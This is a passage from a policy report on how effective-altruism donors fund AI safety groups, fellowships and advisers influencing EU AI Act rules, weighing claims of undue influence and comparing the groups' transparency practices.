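Both watchdogs think readers should know when funding comes from a company. Schyns reported that nine of the academics and civil society representatives in the Commission's expert group on AI had funding ties to Big Tech. One of them, Andrea Renda, held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe and saw no conflict of interest. Schyns also questioned Allied for Startups, a lobby group whose sponsors include Google, Meta and Microsoft. The group claims that its sponsors have no vote, but observers told Schyns that its positions closely match those of the sponsors.

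*Coded for Privileged Access* quotes two AI policy specialists from AI safety groups by name, Farrell and Uuk. They seem to be independent of each other, but Tallinn is a board member of one group and a donor to the other. This doesn't suggest that anyone told Farrell or Uuk what to say, and they didn't say the same thing. But readers who knew about these ties might not count the two specialists as entirely separate voices.

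The report also cites an anonymous source at "a non-profit focusing on AI governance", who said Big Tech companies have more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. The description of the non-profit fits several groups with EA donors as well as groups without any, so readers can't tell who funds the source's employer.

LobbyControl's concerns extend beyond companies. Its *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026) warns about billionaires who gave generously to Donald Trump's campaign and then received important government posts, and names Elon Musk, who was also an early donor to FLI. This weakens the argument that donors need not be disclosed because they are not companies. A group that monitors corporate power can still reasonably be more suspicious of Google, which saves money if a rule is weaker, than of FLI's biggest donor, Buterin, who has no such obvious stake in a stricter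 one.

Readers can also check some claims without knowing who made them. Farrell said the AI Act did not require the drafters to include civil society, and anyone can read the Act to see whether that is true. The Future Society's estimate of ten providers depends on a definition and a list of companies that others can examine. Uuk's view of whom the Commission was helping is harder to check, so his employer's lobbying on the same document matters more.

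A more serious difficulty is that naming only the EA donors would be unfair, because it would imply that their money was worse. The watchdogs quoted rights groups, writers' organisations and the Open Markets Institute too, and many non-profits of this kind depend on foundations. Watchdogs also have a political reason for caution. On 12 November 2026 two MEPs on the right issued a working document proposing limits on EU-funded advocacy and on operating grants for non-profits. The European Environmental Bureau's *Two years of allegations, still no evidence* (2026) objects that the document fails to establish any wrongdoing by the environmental groups it examined. The bureau has an interest in the outcome, but it also supports consistent transparency standards for companies, trade associations and NGOs.

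Watchdogs could easily apply a consistent standard by ending each report with a list of every organisation they quoted, the main funders it declares, and whether it had lobbied on the law in question. To protect unnamed sources, the list would give only their employers' type of funding. Readers would learn little from some funders' names, such as DALHAP Investments. But they would have learned that FLI and The Future Society were trying to change the same rules that the watchdogs were writing about.

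## Does the funding amount to undue influence?

The charge against the EA-linked groups has several steps, and critics seldom set out all of them. The claim is that a few donors supply most of the money and choose grantees who already share their priorities, which shifts the debate without anyone giving instructions. These grantees, and people whose training the donors fund, are then said to get close to officials and change the rules as a result. Critics call this influence undue because the donors hide it, stand to gain from it or answer to nobody. A reader could accept the early steps and still reject the conclusion, so each step needs its own evidence.

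### Money and priorities

The claim about money is the best supported. Almost all the money FLI received in 2025 came from one foundation, and Tallinn supports three of the other four groups. Talos Network, which trains people for careers in European AI policy, wrote in November 2025 that most of its budget had come from Coefficient Giving. It expected previous donors to cover about 80% of the €2.5 million it planned to spend in 2026. The claim is weaker for CFG, whose core funding has no known tie to EA, and for The Future Society, because outsiders can't identify the people behind most of its declared income for 2023.

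Donors also choose recipients who share their priorities. Every foundation does this, including those that pay for digital rights work. But if donors with one set of concerns have far more money than everyone else, their grants can tilt the debate even though nobody could object to any single one.

AlgorithmWatch makes this argument in the most detail. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that AI poses long-term risks and that future people matter morally. They object to the way many longtermists and effective altruists compare problems, and to the amount of money and political support this method attracts.

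Critics begin by objecting that superintelligent AI is treated as inevitable. Policy could encourage or prevent its development, but people who assume it is coming build every other choice around it. The public then debates how to give the machine human values instead of asking what kinds of AI it wants and who should build them.

Their next objection is to the arithmetic. Suppose that a quadrillion people (10<sup>15</sup>) could live in the future, and that some measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is a billion lives:

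10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup>

No measure against discrimination could compete with that. But the figures here are invented, and Loi and colleagues complain that the real ones are not much better. Researchers ask experts to estimate the probability of such events, then use those estimates in calculations as if they were measurements.

Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a global threat. They find this path to collapse about as plausible as an AI that escapes control, yet longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

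The method is also less neutral than it looks. It adds up benefits, so it has no place for the view, held by many people, that a basic right sets a limit no benefit elsewhere can outweigh. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so preventing it doesn't sound like a political choice.

Finally, AlgorithmWatch argues that companies lose nothing by worrying about superintelligence, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. The paper names FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations, and cites a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with an American senator. In a note for European readers, Loi and colleagues compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP who then becomes chair of the committee writing the EU's AI rules.

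### Can one law cover both kinds of harm?

Parts of this argument are open to challenge. Loi and colleagues write that expected utility theory ideally works with objective probabilities, such as those of coin flips. But since Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, economists and philosophers have also built the theory on a person's own degrees of belief. Governments have to act on such guesses, for instance when they decide how much vaccine to store for a possible pandemic. Difficulty in estimating a risk is a reason to distrust low figures as well as high ones.

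The case for regulating powerful models also doesn't depend on future generations. Beth Barnes runs METR, an American non-profit that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) quotes her argument that even a 1% chance of an AI takeover would be too much for someone who cares only about people alive now. If a takeover killed everybody, a 1% chance would mean about 80 million expected deaths. The argument depends on 1% being a credible estimate, and the Irish Times points out that the International AI Safety Report found experts split on whether such outcomes are plausible at all.

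The claim that companies lose nothing also fits voluntary pledges better than EU law, since Google lobbied against the AI Act's top tier.

Loi and colleagues say that work on present and future harms could in theory be complementary, but they think the two clash because longtermist reasoning always ranks extinction first. Lawmakers don't have to adopt that ranking, and in the AI Act they didn't. The Act added duties for the most capable models without replacing the bans or the high-risk rules. The two camps do compete for scarce resources, such as the time of drafters and inspectors. AlgorithmWatch's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about how officials will enforce the Act than as an account of how the EU wrote it.

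The complaint about "outsized resources" also describes worldwide research funding better than funding in Brussels. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports the rights camp, raised €10 million in 18 months. Published grants to The Future Society, SaferAI and Pour Demain total about $2 million over five years, and FLI spent less than half a million euros on EU advocacy in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the rights fund works in many countries and part of the safety groups' income is unknown, but it gives no sign that safety donors are outspending the rights camp's donors in Europe.

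### The fellowships

EA money has gone furthest in Brussels in training people. Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2022) described a programme meant to give effective altruists a head start in shaping European AI policy. The fellowship offered stipends of €1,250 to €1,750 a month, with support from the Long-Term Future Fund. One group of fellows would work at host organisations such as The Future Society and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), and another would get help applying for jobs at the Commission or in party politics. The organisers reasoned that getting in was hard, but people who managed it could influence European technology policy for the better.

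Training for Good later became Talos Network, which reported 32 applications in 2022 and nearly 1,000 for its spring 2025 intake (Talos Network, 2024). By November 2025, 58 of its 83 alumni worked in roles that it counts as contributing directly to AI policy and safety, at places including the AI Office, the OECD and national parliaments. Charity Entrepreneurship, which gave Training for Good its first $175,000, wrote in 2023 that some former fellows were advising MEPs on the AI Act.

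The former fellows' work for MEPs comes close to the case Loi and colleagues imagined, in which a foundation pays for the adviser. But the fellows had finished the programme, and there is no evidence that a donor was still paying them at the time.

Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records a grant of $662,378, probably from July 2024, in addition to those already listed. This brings the published grants to the organisation under its two names to about $2.6 million, more than the combined published grants to The Future Society, SaferAI and Pour Demain.

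Talos usually spends about €20,000 on a six-month placement, and the host gets a researcher for free. In *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) introduced three fellows, two of them for its advanced AI team, and said that Talos was funding their placements. At the usual cost, the three placements are worth about €60,000. CFG's core funders have no known tie to EA, but it still benefits from a programme that Coefficient Giving has mostly paid for.

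According to Talos, all five of the Brussels groups have hosted fellows, but so have the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Open Markets Institute, which are closer to the rights camp or to critics of Big Tech. A donor who wanted to drown out those organisations would be unlikely to pay for their staff. However, Talos picks the candidates it offers, and CFG describes the safe deployment of advanced AI as the core of the programme. A rights group that accepts a researcher free of charge may well get one whose main interest is catastrophic risk, although at least in the first year, hosts interviewed the candidates and could turn them down.

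The fellowship also brings people into contact with officials. Mason-Williams recalls in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* that speakers at the week-long summit in Brussels came from the AI Office, its parent department in the Commission, and FLI. This is modest evidence of access, since officials speak at many events, but few young researchers meet their future regulators and an active lobby group in the same week.

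Talos told donors that European governments and think tanks can be wary of fellows whose pay comes entirely from one American funder, and that internal rules sometimes prevent them from accepting such fellows. It therefore asked for €200,000 from other sources to reserve for placements in government institutions. This would resolve concerns about who pays the stipend, but not concerns about who chose and trained the fellow, because the rest of the budget would still come mainly from the existing donors.

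How much the programme changes policy depends on who would otherwise have got the jobs. One reader of Talos's appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe than the people employers would have hired instead. Critics need an answer to the same question, because a fellow who replaces someone with the same views hasn't changed anything.

### Officials with "links"

In March 2026 Bertuzzi reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that an agenda focused on catastrophic risk was gaining influence there. This is the most serious claim about access because the unit supervises the most capable models.

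The unit is small. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told an MEP it has over 40 staff in an Office of more than 140. Virkkunen said most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This doesn't contradict Bertuzzi, since a cybersecurity specialist can also be an effective altruist.

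It is harder to decide what counts as a link. Someone who gives a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can has made a real commitment to the movement. A Talos fellowship shows that a donor once paid for someone's training, and another person might only have worked for an organisation that received EA money. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, early recruits to the unit came from Oxford University, the RAND Corporation, Google and the British government's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy has given money to RAND, so a loose definition would count everyone who has worked there. By the same standard, the recruit from Google has a link to a company that the unit regulates, which is a more familiar kind of conflict.

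*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by the US student newspaper The Stanford Review, uses an even looser definition. Its evidence against one campaigner includes an EA forum account dating from 2015 and a talk at an EA conference in 2016. It also states that Tallinn leads FLI, but he sits on the board and Max Tegmark is president. This kind of evidence can show that people know each other, but not that any of them influenced a decision.

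The presence of effective altruists in the safety unit also has an innocent explanation. The movement took catastrophic AI risk seriously when few others did, and its members wanted these jobs. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024), an anonymous post on the movement's forum, called the new AI Office the largest opportunity for impact and urged readers to apply and to encourage talented friends. 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* still lists the Office among promising employers for people who want advanced AI to go well. The Office had to recruit EU citizens on salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, while leading AI companies pay technical staff far more. People who think the danger is urgent are more likely than others to accept the lower pay.

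This explanation means the officials were not acting on a donor's orders, but it doesn't resolve AlgorithmWatch's worry. A unit that recruits mainly people with one view of risk may look hardest for the risks they expect. The best evidence would be the unit's record since its enforcement powers began in August 2026, because a list of officials' former employers would not show whether this has happened. If its requests to companies concerned only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and not harm to fundamental rights, Bertuzzi's claim about a growing agenda would have solid support.

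The groups have also lobbied over staffing at the EU AI Office. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, an article for CFG, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission not to appoint one of its own officials as lead scientific adviser. They argued that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a suitable AI scientist, and pointed out that Britain and the United States had hired researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI. Risto Uuk of FLI told Transformer that the Office needed more staff to meet its legal deadlines. Transformer disclosed that FLI funds its publisher. Both requests are reasonable in themselves, and neither group proposed particular people.

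The Commission's use of outside experts raises the same issue. It hired METR, among others, to help its regulators spot signs that AI models are evading human control. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, so the EU is taking advice from people who depend on companies for access to models and who also think the danger is grave. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so such overlaps are hard to avoid.

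The AI Act also created a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026), published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), announced that one of them is a CAIS researcher. CAIS is the American non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and Open Philanthropy has funded it. One member's ties are weak evidence about the panel as a whole, but the Act requires every expert to publish a declaration of interests, so the others can be checked. The Act also requires the experts to be independent of AI companies. It does not require them to be independent of foundations, so a researcher whose salary comes from Coefficient Giving could serve without breaking any rule.

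### How discrimination became an optional risk

None of this shows that the funding changed a rule. The Code of Practice is the best place to look for such an effect, because its drafts are public and one change to them is what critics of EA would predict. The drafters first required companies to assess their models for large-scale discrimination, then made that assessment optional.

| Version | Date | Treatment of discrimination |
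|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | One of six systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Still mandatory, but the draft adds a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft | March 2025 | On the optional list, leaving four mandatory risks |
| Adopted Code | 10 July 2025 | No optional list; four named risks for every signatory, and discrimination not among them |

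Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, write that discrimination became optional in the second draft. But Corporate Europe Observatory dates the change to the third, as do Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. The later date is more convincing because Google and Microsoft would have had no reason to ask for the change if the drafters had already made it.

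The watchdogs attribute the move to those two companies, which asked for it in identical wording in their confidential papers. The rest of the third draft fits their account, since it also softened the duties on copyright, where companies had pushed hardest and EA donors have no known interest. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on 24 March 2025 defended lighter requirements as a way to keep Europe from missing out on innovation. The drafters also needed companies to sign, since a voluntary code without signatories would be worthless.

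A critic of EA could point out that three of the four risks that stayed mandatory (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) are the movement's main fears about AI. The drafters' reasoning would also seem natural to someone who already thinks of AI risk in terms of ever more powerful systems. They took "systemic risk" to mean risks that arise from "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk that a chatbot helps to design a pathogen fits this definition easily because it grows as the chatbot becomes more capable, whereas a chatbot that discriminates may be no worse than a much weaker one that does the same.

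The critic could also point to the people who drafted the Code. Talos says that one of its alumni, whom it doesn't name, co-chaired a working group. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives the title of co-chair only to the two leaders of the group on transparency and copyright, so Talos may have meant one of the eight vice-chairs. Either way, a programme with EA funding had trained one of the thirteen drafters. The AI Office had chosen the drafters partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests.

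The safety groups' actions count against this explanation. In March 2025 sixteen organisations and individuals signed a letter to Virkkunen, published as CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), asking the Commission to restore fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the list of systemic risks. Pour Demain and The Future Society, both of which receive money from Tallinn, signed it alongside Article 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. If their donors' agenda lay behind the change, these two groups were campaigning against that agenda. FLI, SaferAI and CFG did not sign, which could mean that they disagreed, were not asked, or preferred to make the point elsewhere.

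The drafters had also said they wanted to follow safety frameworks that many companies already used, but the signatories found that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to cover human rights. To the drafters' argument that discrimination arises when a business builds a product on a model, the signatories reply that the Act makes model developers responsible for systemic risks throughout, whatever duties fall on others. On the definition of systemic risk, they cite the Act's recitals and a letter from the politicians who negotiated the law, who said that a risk can be systemic simply because a model reaches so many people. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples.

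The companies' frameworks suggest that both explanations could be partly right. The drafters' list of frameworks included one from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prominent in the early EA movement. Ideas about catastrophe may therefore have reached the Code through the industry's own documents, without any advocacy group's help. On the present evidence, industry pressure best explains why the list of risks got shorter between December and March, since the drafters' beliefs can hardly have changed in three months. The focus on capability may explain which four risks stayed on it.

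Documents could settle much of this. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and asked for more on the second by 15 January 2025. A submission in which FLI, SaferAI or another safety group asked them to narrow the list would give critics of EA the evidence they lack. A working version from before that deadline that already had discrimination on the optional list would weaken the case against Google and Microsoft. Minutes of the companies' workshops and any notes on the drafters' reasons would also help. Someone could use the EU's freedom of information rules to request the documents that the Commission holds.

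The adopted Code partly reverses this. Torchio and Goodger welcome the removal of the two lists. Signatories must now analyse whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic for their own model. But a company can still decide for itself that discrimination is not systemic, whereas every signatory must assess the four named risks. Torchio and Goodger want the next review of the Code, due by 2027 at the latest, to name discrimination. They thank experts from Pour Demain and FLI for contributing to the paper, another sign that the safety groups don't oppose this change.

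The final text was also a mixed result for people who worry about catastrophe. The drafters removed protection for whistleblowers and the requirement that companies assess whether their own safety measures are adequate. They kept outside evaluation of new models, with an exception for models similar to ones already judged safe. FLI wanted compulsory outside testing, so it got most of what it asked for. But the second draft already contained a commitment on external assessment, six months before FLI's goal appeared in the German lobby register. FLI may have helped to keep that commitment in the Code, but there is no public evidence on whether it had a role in introducing it.

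### Donors with shares in AI companies

Funding looks more like lobbying than philanthropy when the donor stands to gain from it, and some donors do have a financial interest in AI. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round, of $124 million, with Moskovitz taking part. Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026) notes that Bankman-Fried was another early investor. There are family ties as well. According to AFP, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works at the company.

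These interests have become much larger. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Even a small stake held since 2021 would be very valuable, and its price could depend partly on how strictly the EU enforces its rules.

The groups' demands, however, don't look like ones Anthropic's shareholders would make. The groups wanted binding duties for every provider of a very capable model, with fines and outside testing, and those duties apply to Anthropic. Buterin, whose gift transformed FLI, has no obvious stake in AI companies.

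A suspicious reader could answer that regulation sometimes helps the companies it regulates. Anthropic already had a safety framework when the drafters began, so complying with the Code is easier for it than for a rival starting from nothing. Mistral, a French competitor, was among the companies that asked for a two-year pause. But the heaviest duties apply only above a very high level of computing power, and the drafters promised simpler rules for small firms, so most start-ups would never face those duties.

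The best test would be an issue on which the groups and Anthropic disagreed. FLI took such a position in March 2023, when it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which would have stopped Anthropic's work along with everyone else's. This is strong evidence about FLI but not about the other four groups. A register of donors' shareholdings would let readers make the comparison for each of them, but no EU rule requires one.

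Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA should not lead the opposition to AI companies, because its ties to them are too strong and it is too willing to leave the future to AI. If that is right, the sign of undue influence in Brussels would be a policy that groups don't call for, such as a ban on superintelligence, and such an omission is difficult to trace to a donor.

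### Hidden or unaccountable?

The influence is partly hidden. Talos publishes its hosts, CFG names its fellows, and Tallinn's grants are online, but the owner of DALHAP Investments, The Future Society's largest declared contributor in 2023, is not publicly known. The writer who urged effective altruists to join the AI Office stayed anonymous because discussing such plans openly could harm their reputation, which suggests that some people in the network expected people in Brussels to disapprove.

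The donors are also unaccountable in the sense that no voter or member can remove them. The same is true of the Ford Foundation and Luminate, so a critic who calls EA money undue for this reason must object to the foundations that fund rights groups too. Elected politicians still decide what becomes law, and they can ignore the advice of any group these donors fund. This protects the text of the AI Act better than the Code, which appointed experts wrote and Parliament never voted on.

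Critics who call the influence out of proportion to public support would need evidence of what the public wants. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing concern about AI risk among Americans. If Europeans feel the same, the donors are funding a view that many people hold, though those people may not want the particular rules the groups propose.

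### The charge from opponents of regulation

David Sacks and others in the Trump administration make what sounds like the same accusation, also describing a network of wealthy donors and neutral-sounding organisations. A White House memo, quoted by AFP, accused the movement of caring more about shrimp than about families.

Their complaint is close to the opposite of AlgorithmWatch's. Sacks thinks the network invents or exaggerates dangers to get tougher AI regulation, while AlgorithmWatch thinks the network's emphasis on distant dangers lets companies escape accountability for the harm they do now. Sacks would be content with fewer rules, but AlgorithmWatch wants officials to enforce more rules against those companies.

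The Code of Practice fits poorly with Sacks's account, because Google and Microsoft would probably not have got the change they asked for if EA donors had controlled the drafting in order to burden American companies. The administration also tried to influence the result. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to complain that the Code was too burdensome, and pressed for a pause in applying the AI Act. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so it is fair to ask about his self-interest too.

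Forlini reports that critics see the attack on EA as a distraction from public concern about AI. The attack also creates a difficulty for rights advocates in Brussels. They could easily borrow the lists of EA "links" compiled by people who want no regulation, but those lists rest on the premise that any concern about AI is suspect, and they would include several of the rights groups that have hosted Talos fellows.

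## How the groups answer on independence and transparency

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) all call themselves independent, but they back up the claim to very different degrees. The Good Lobby points out that the label gives think tanks credibility and privileged access to the EU institutions, and that the Commission sometimes uses their reports to try out new ideas.

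### What each group publishes

The table draws on the groups' own websites, accounts and official filings. A blank means searches found no statement. SaferAI and Pour Demain in particular may have policies the searches missed.

| Group | Donors named | Accounts | Conflict-of-interest rules | Industry money | Limit on one donor's share | Funders' say over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Largest donors; recent amount only for the Lightcone Foundation | Audited accounts and US tax return | Published policy | Refuses Big Tech and AI companies | | None, apart from Tallinn as a director |
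| The Future Society | Five for 2023, with amounts, in the Transparency Register | US tax return | | Accepts sponsors for its annual conference | | |
| Pour Demain | | | | | | |
| SaferAI | Mentions several backers without naming them | | | | | |
| CFG | Yes, without amounts | Yearly financial form required in the Netherlands | | Refuses it as "primary" funding | Aims for no majority donor | |

FLI publishes the most. Its *Finances* page breaks down its spending and links to its tax return, its Register entry and its conflict-of-interest policy.

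The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is also fairly transparent. It spent €7.28 million in 2025 against an income of €5.58 million, and covered the difference from reserves built up from earlier core funding. Its annual report thanks its supporters but doesn't show how much each gave. The report gives a Transparency Register number, so CFG is registered as a lobbyist.

The Future Society's funding is harder to trace. The menus on its *Press Room* page lead to pages about its team, board and work, but none about its funding. Readers have to look for its funders in its Register entry, and most of the names listed there are uninformative.

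According to SaferAI's funding page on Manifund, the group's founder and executive director, Siméon Campos, had been drawing no salary and was supporting himself from other grants. SaferAI wanted to use part of its next $300,000 to put him on the payroll. Until it did, even a complete list of SaferAI's donors would have left out whoever was supporting him.

There is almost no information on how Pour Demain answers questions about its independence and transparency. An OECD profile of its AI programme manager, David Marti, describes it as a Swiss think tank that talks to science, politics, civil society and industry. The profile lists him under "Business", which is probably just a badly chosen category but could easily mislead readers about who employs him.

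### What a donor list shows

Naming donors lets outsiders see how dependent a group is, but doesn't make the group less dependent. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says on its website that it has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014 and continually tries to diversify its income. It also says it did little fundraising in 2025 and covered its costs from "funds functioning as an endowment".

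The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relied mainly on a grant in 2025, not its own savings. Its *Financial Statements* for that year show that $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in revenue was a grant from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. All other donors together gave $36,821, less than a tenth of one percent of contributions. FLI ended the year with net assets of only $4.3 million.

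The website and the accounts are consistent only if FLI regards Lightcone's money as its own endowment. This strongly supports Kindora's report that FLI set up the foundation with a very large grant, and makes it almost certain that Buterin's 2021 gift still pays for most of FLI's work. FLI deserves credit for publishing accounts detailed enough for readers to work this out, but its *Finances* page mentions 1,800 donations without naming Lightcone.

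Other small organisations in Brussels publish the amounts they receive. Open Future, a digital policy group that also relies on foundation grants, lists €210,000 from Open Society Foundations for 2021–22 and a later grant of $300,000 over three years. Transparency International EU publishes its overall budget, about €1 million for 2026, and exact sums such as €304,481 from the Adessium Foundation. CFG spends seven times as much as Transparency International EU, so its size doesn't justify withholding amounts. It may have promised some donors confidentiality, but it could still publish each gift as a range.

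### Refusing industry money

FLI takes no money from governments, Big Tech or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples of such companies. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, since a group funded by Anthropic would raise suspicion if it lobbied on Anthropic's legal duties.

As worded, however, the rule covers companies but not the people who own them. Tallinn could give to FLI even though he led Anthropic's first large funding round, and so could Musk, even though FLI refuses money from his company. A ban on gifts from large shareholders would be stricter, but it would be difficult to enforce now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares. Asking major donors to declare their holdings in AI companies would be more practical.

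The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has a looser rule. It doesn't accept "primary" funding from governments or corporations, which leaves room for smaller amounts. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, funds one of its projects on cooling the climate. Nothing suggests that CFG has also taken corporate money, although the rule would allow it.

CFG also refuses money from political parties and from groups that exist to further party interests. On the same page it discloses that the Dreamery Foundation, one of its two founding donors, has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties in the Netherlands, in Germany and at European level. The rule stops a party from buying CFG's work but doesn't make its funding politically neutral. The disclosure lets readers take that into account.

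### Promises about donors' influence

FLI says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Outsiders usually can't check a claim like this, because a funder's influence may come through a phone call or through staff guessing what the funder would like.

In this case there is some outside evidence, since Buterin himself agrees, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. He has also publicly criticized what FLI did with the money. The cryptocurrency exchange BingX reports in *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* that he expected the institute to cash in $10 million to $25 million of the tokens he gave, but it raised about $500 million. He thinks FLI has moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political campaigning about AI, and that some of the safeguards it proposes for AI models and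 for machines that make biological material are too fragile.

FLI has carried on despite objections from the man who funded it, which is better evidence of independence from a donor than any written policy. It also shows that outsiders can do little if the institute goes wrong, since even he can only complain. This evidence doesn't apply to The Future Society or SaferAI, which depend on new grants.

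Tallinn differs from the other donors to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) because he sits on its board. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page stated that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". The current version says that he takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others, and that no other donor has influence. FLI disclosed Tallinn's influence in both versions, though it could easily have left it out.

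How much the policy helps depends on whether it treats a director's shares as a conflict. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had an advisory board chaired by Allan Dafoe, who also worked at Google DeepMind. GovAI sets out a clear rule in *Conflict of interest*. It asks people with a moderate or strong conflict to stay out of the decision, and people with a strong one not to offer opinions on it either.

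A recusal rule as strict as GovAI's would be awkward for FLI. Nearly everything FLI asks of lawmakers would affect Anthropic, so a director with a large stake in the company would have to sit out most of the board's important discussions, and outsiders would have to trust that he had. Recusal also applies to one person and one decision at a time, so it can't correct for a board whose members were chosen because they already agreed with each other.

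### More donors with the same outlook

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is the only one of the five groups known to have set a target for any single donor's share of its income. In its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), the board says it would ultimately like no donor to provide a majority of CFG's yearly income, but expects this to take time. The founding grants covered CFG's baseline costs for five years, so it has to find other donors anyway.

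Reaching the target would protect CFG from losing most of its budget if one foundation changed its mind. It would do less about Steven Schuurman's board roles, because it applies only to donations. The plan confirms that he chairs the three-member board of the Dutch foundation. He also represents that foundation on the board of the Belgian association that employs the Brussels staff, where the only other member is his co-founder, Laurens de Groot. CFG planned to add two directors to the Dutch board in 2026, but de Groot was to be one of them.

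New donors may also have more say over the work than the old ones did. The founding money covered whatever CFG needed, but much of the new money pays for particular programmes, which lets donors choose the subjects they fund.

Diversifying income doesn't necessarily bring in different views either. GovAI reported that most of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund among its other main institutional funders. Tallinn provides much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and the Long-Term Future Fund has received some of his money through it. All three funders also give priority to preventing catastrophes from AI. Having three funders would help GovAI if one of them closed, but not if all three were wrong about which risks matter.

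The same problem could arise on a smaller scale at The Future Society or SaferAI, where recruiting a second donor from the same network would only appear to be progress. A better measure would be whether a group has any major funder who disagrees with the others about AI. The Future Society did reasonably well by that measure in 2023, because the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation was among its contributors.

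The funding rules of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) may soon stop applying to its advanced AI work, which is the most relevant to this report. According to a news item on the page of *CFG announces Climate Horizons Fellowship*, the advanced AI team is leaving to form a new foundation called Arq, led by Max Reddel. Arq will have to decide for itself whether to name its donors, which industry money to refuse and whether to cap any donor's share of its funding.

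### Wider arguments in the groups' defence

Defenders of this funding argue that nobody else will pay for a counterweight to the technology industry. In *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, the European AI & Society Fund makes the same argument for funding rights groups.

Given what the industry spends on lobbying, this is a good argument for having the money, but a less convincing one that philanthropy is the only option. LobbyControl lives mostly on its members' contributions. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) found that most of its grantees also look for individual donations, membership fees, or money from EU programmes and national governments, though these sources are rarely enough. Grantees most wanted core funding that lasts several years, and without it some were offering staff short, almost precarious contracts. Many also struggled to get introductions to funders that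 accept applications by invitation only, which shows how much power foundations have over which groups can act as a counterweight to industry.

The argument also doesn't justify secrecy. The Future Society could balance Google just as well if the public knew who owned DALHAP Investments.

Another defence is that the groups say openly what they want. CFG lists "influence" among its tasks in its policy plan and promises to advocate for a limited set of EU policies. In their 2022 thread, Brakel and Uuk set out FLI's priorities in Europe and named five countries they had engaged with, including Sweden and France.

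One reader asked Brakel and Uuk how they chose their channels of influence, whether they had estimated their chances of success, and which EU institution was most receptive. They answered only a question about member states in public and sent the reader further answers by private message. Any lobbyist would be careful about such things. Still, knowing a group's aims lets people judge its proposals on their merits, which is probably more useful to an MEP than a list of foundations, though it doesn't explain why three well-prepared organisations back this proposal rather than another.

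The groups can also point out that their critics in the rights camp depend on foundations, including for fellowships. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund and its 17 funding partners supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries.

The rights groups do well on corporate money, since only one of the fund's grantees reported accepting corporate donations in 2023, though several did paid consultancy. The safety groups also compare poorly on disclosure, since Open Future and Transparency International EU publish figures that CFG, SaferAI and Pour Demain apparently don't.

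### Criticism from inside the movement

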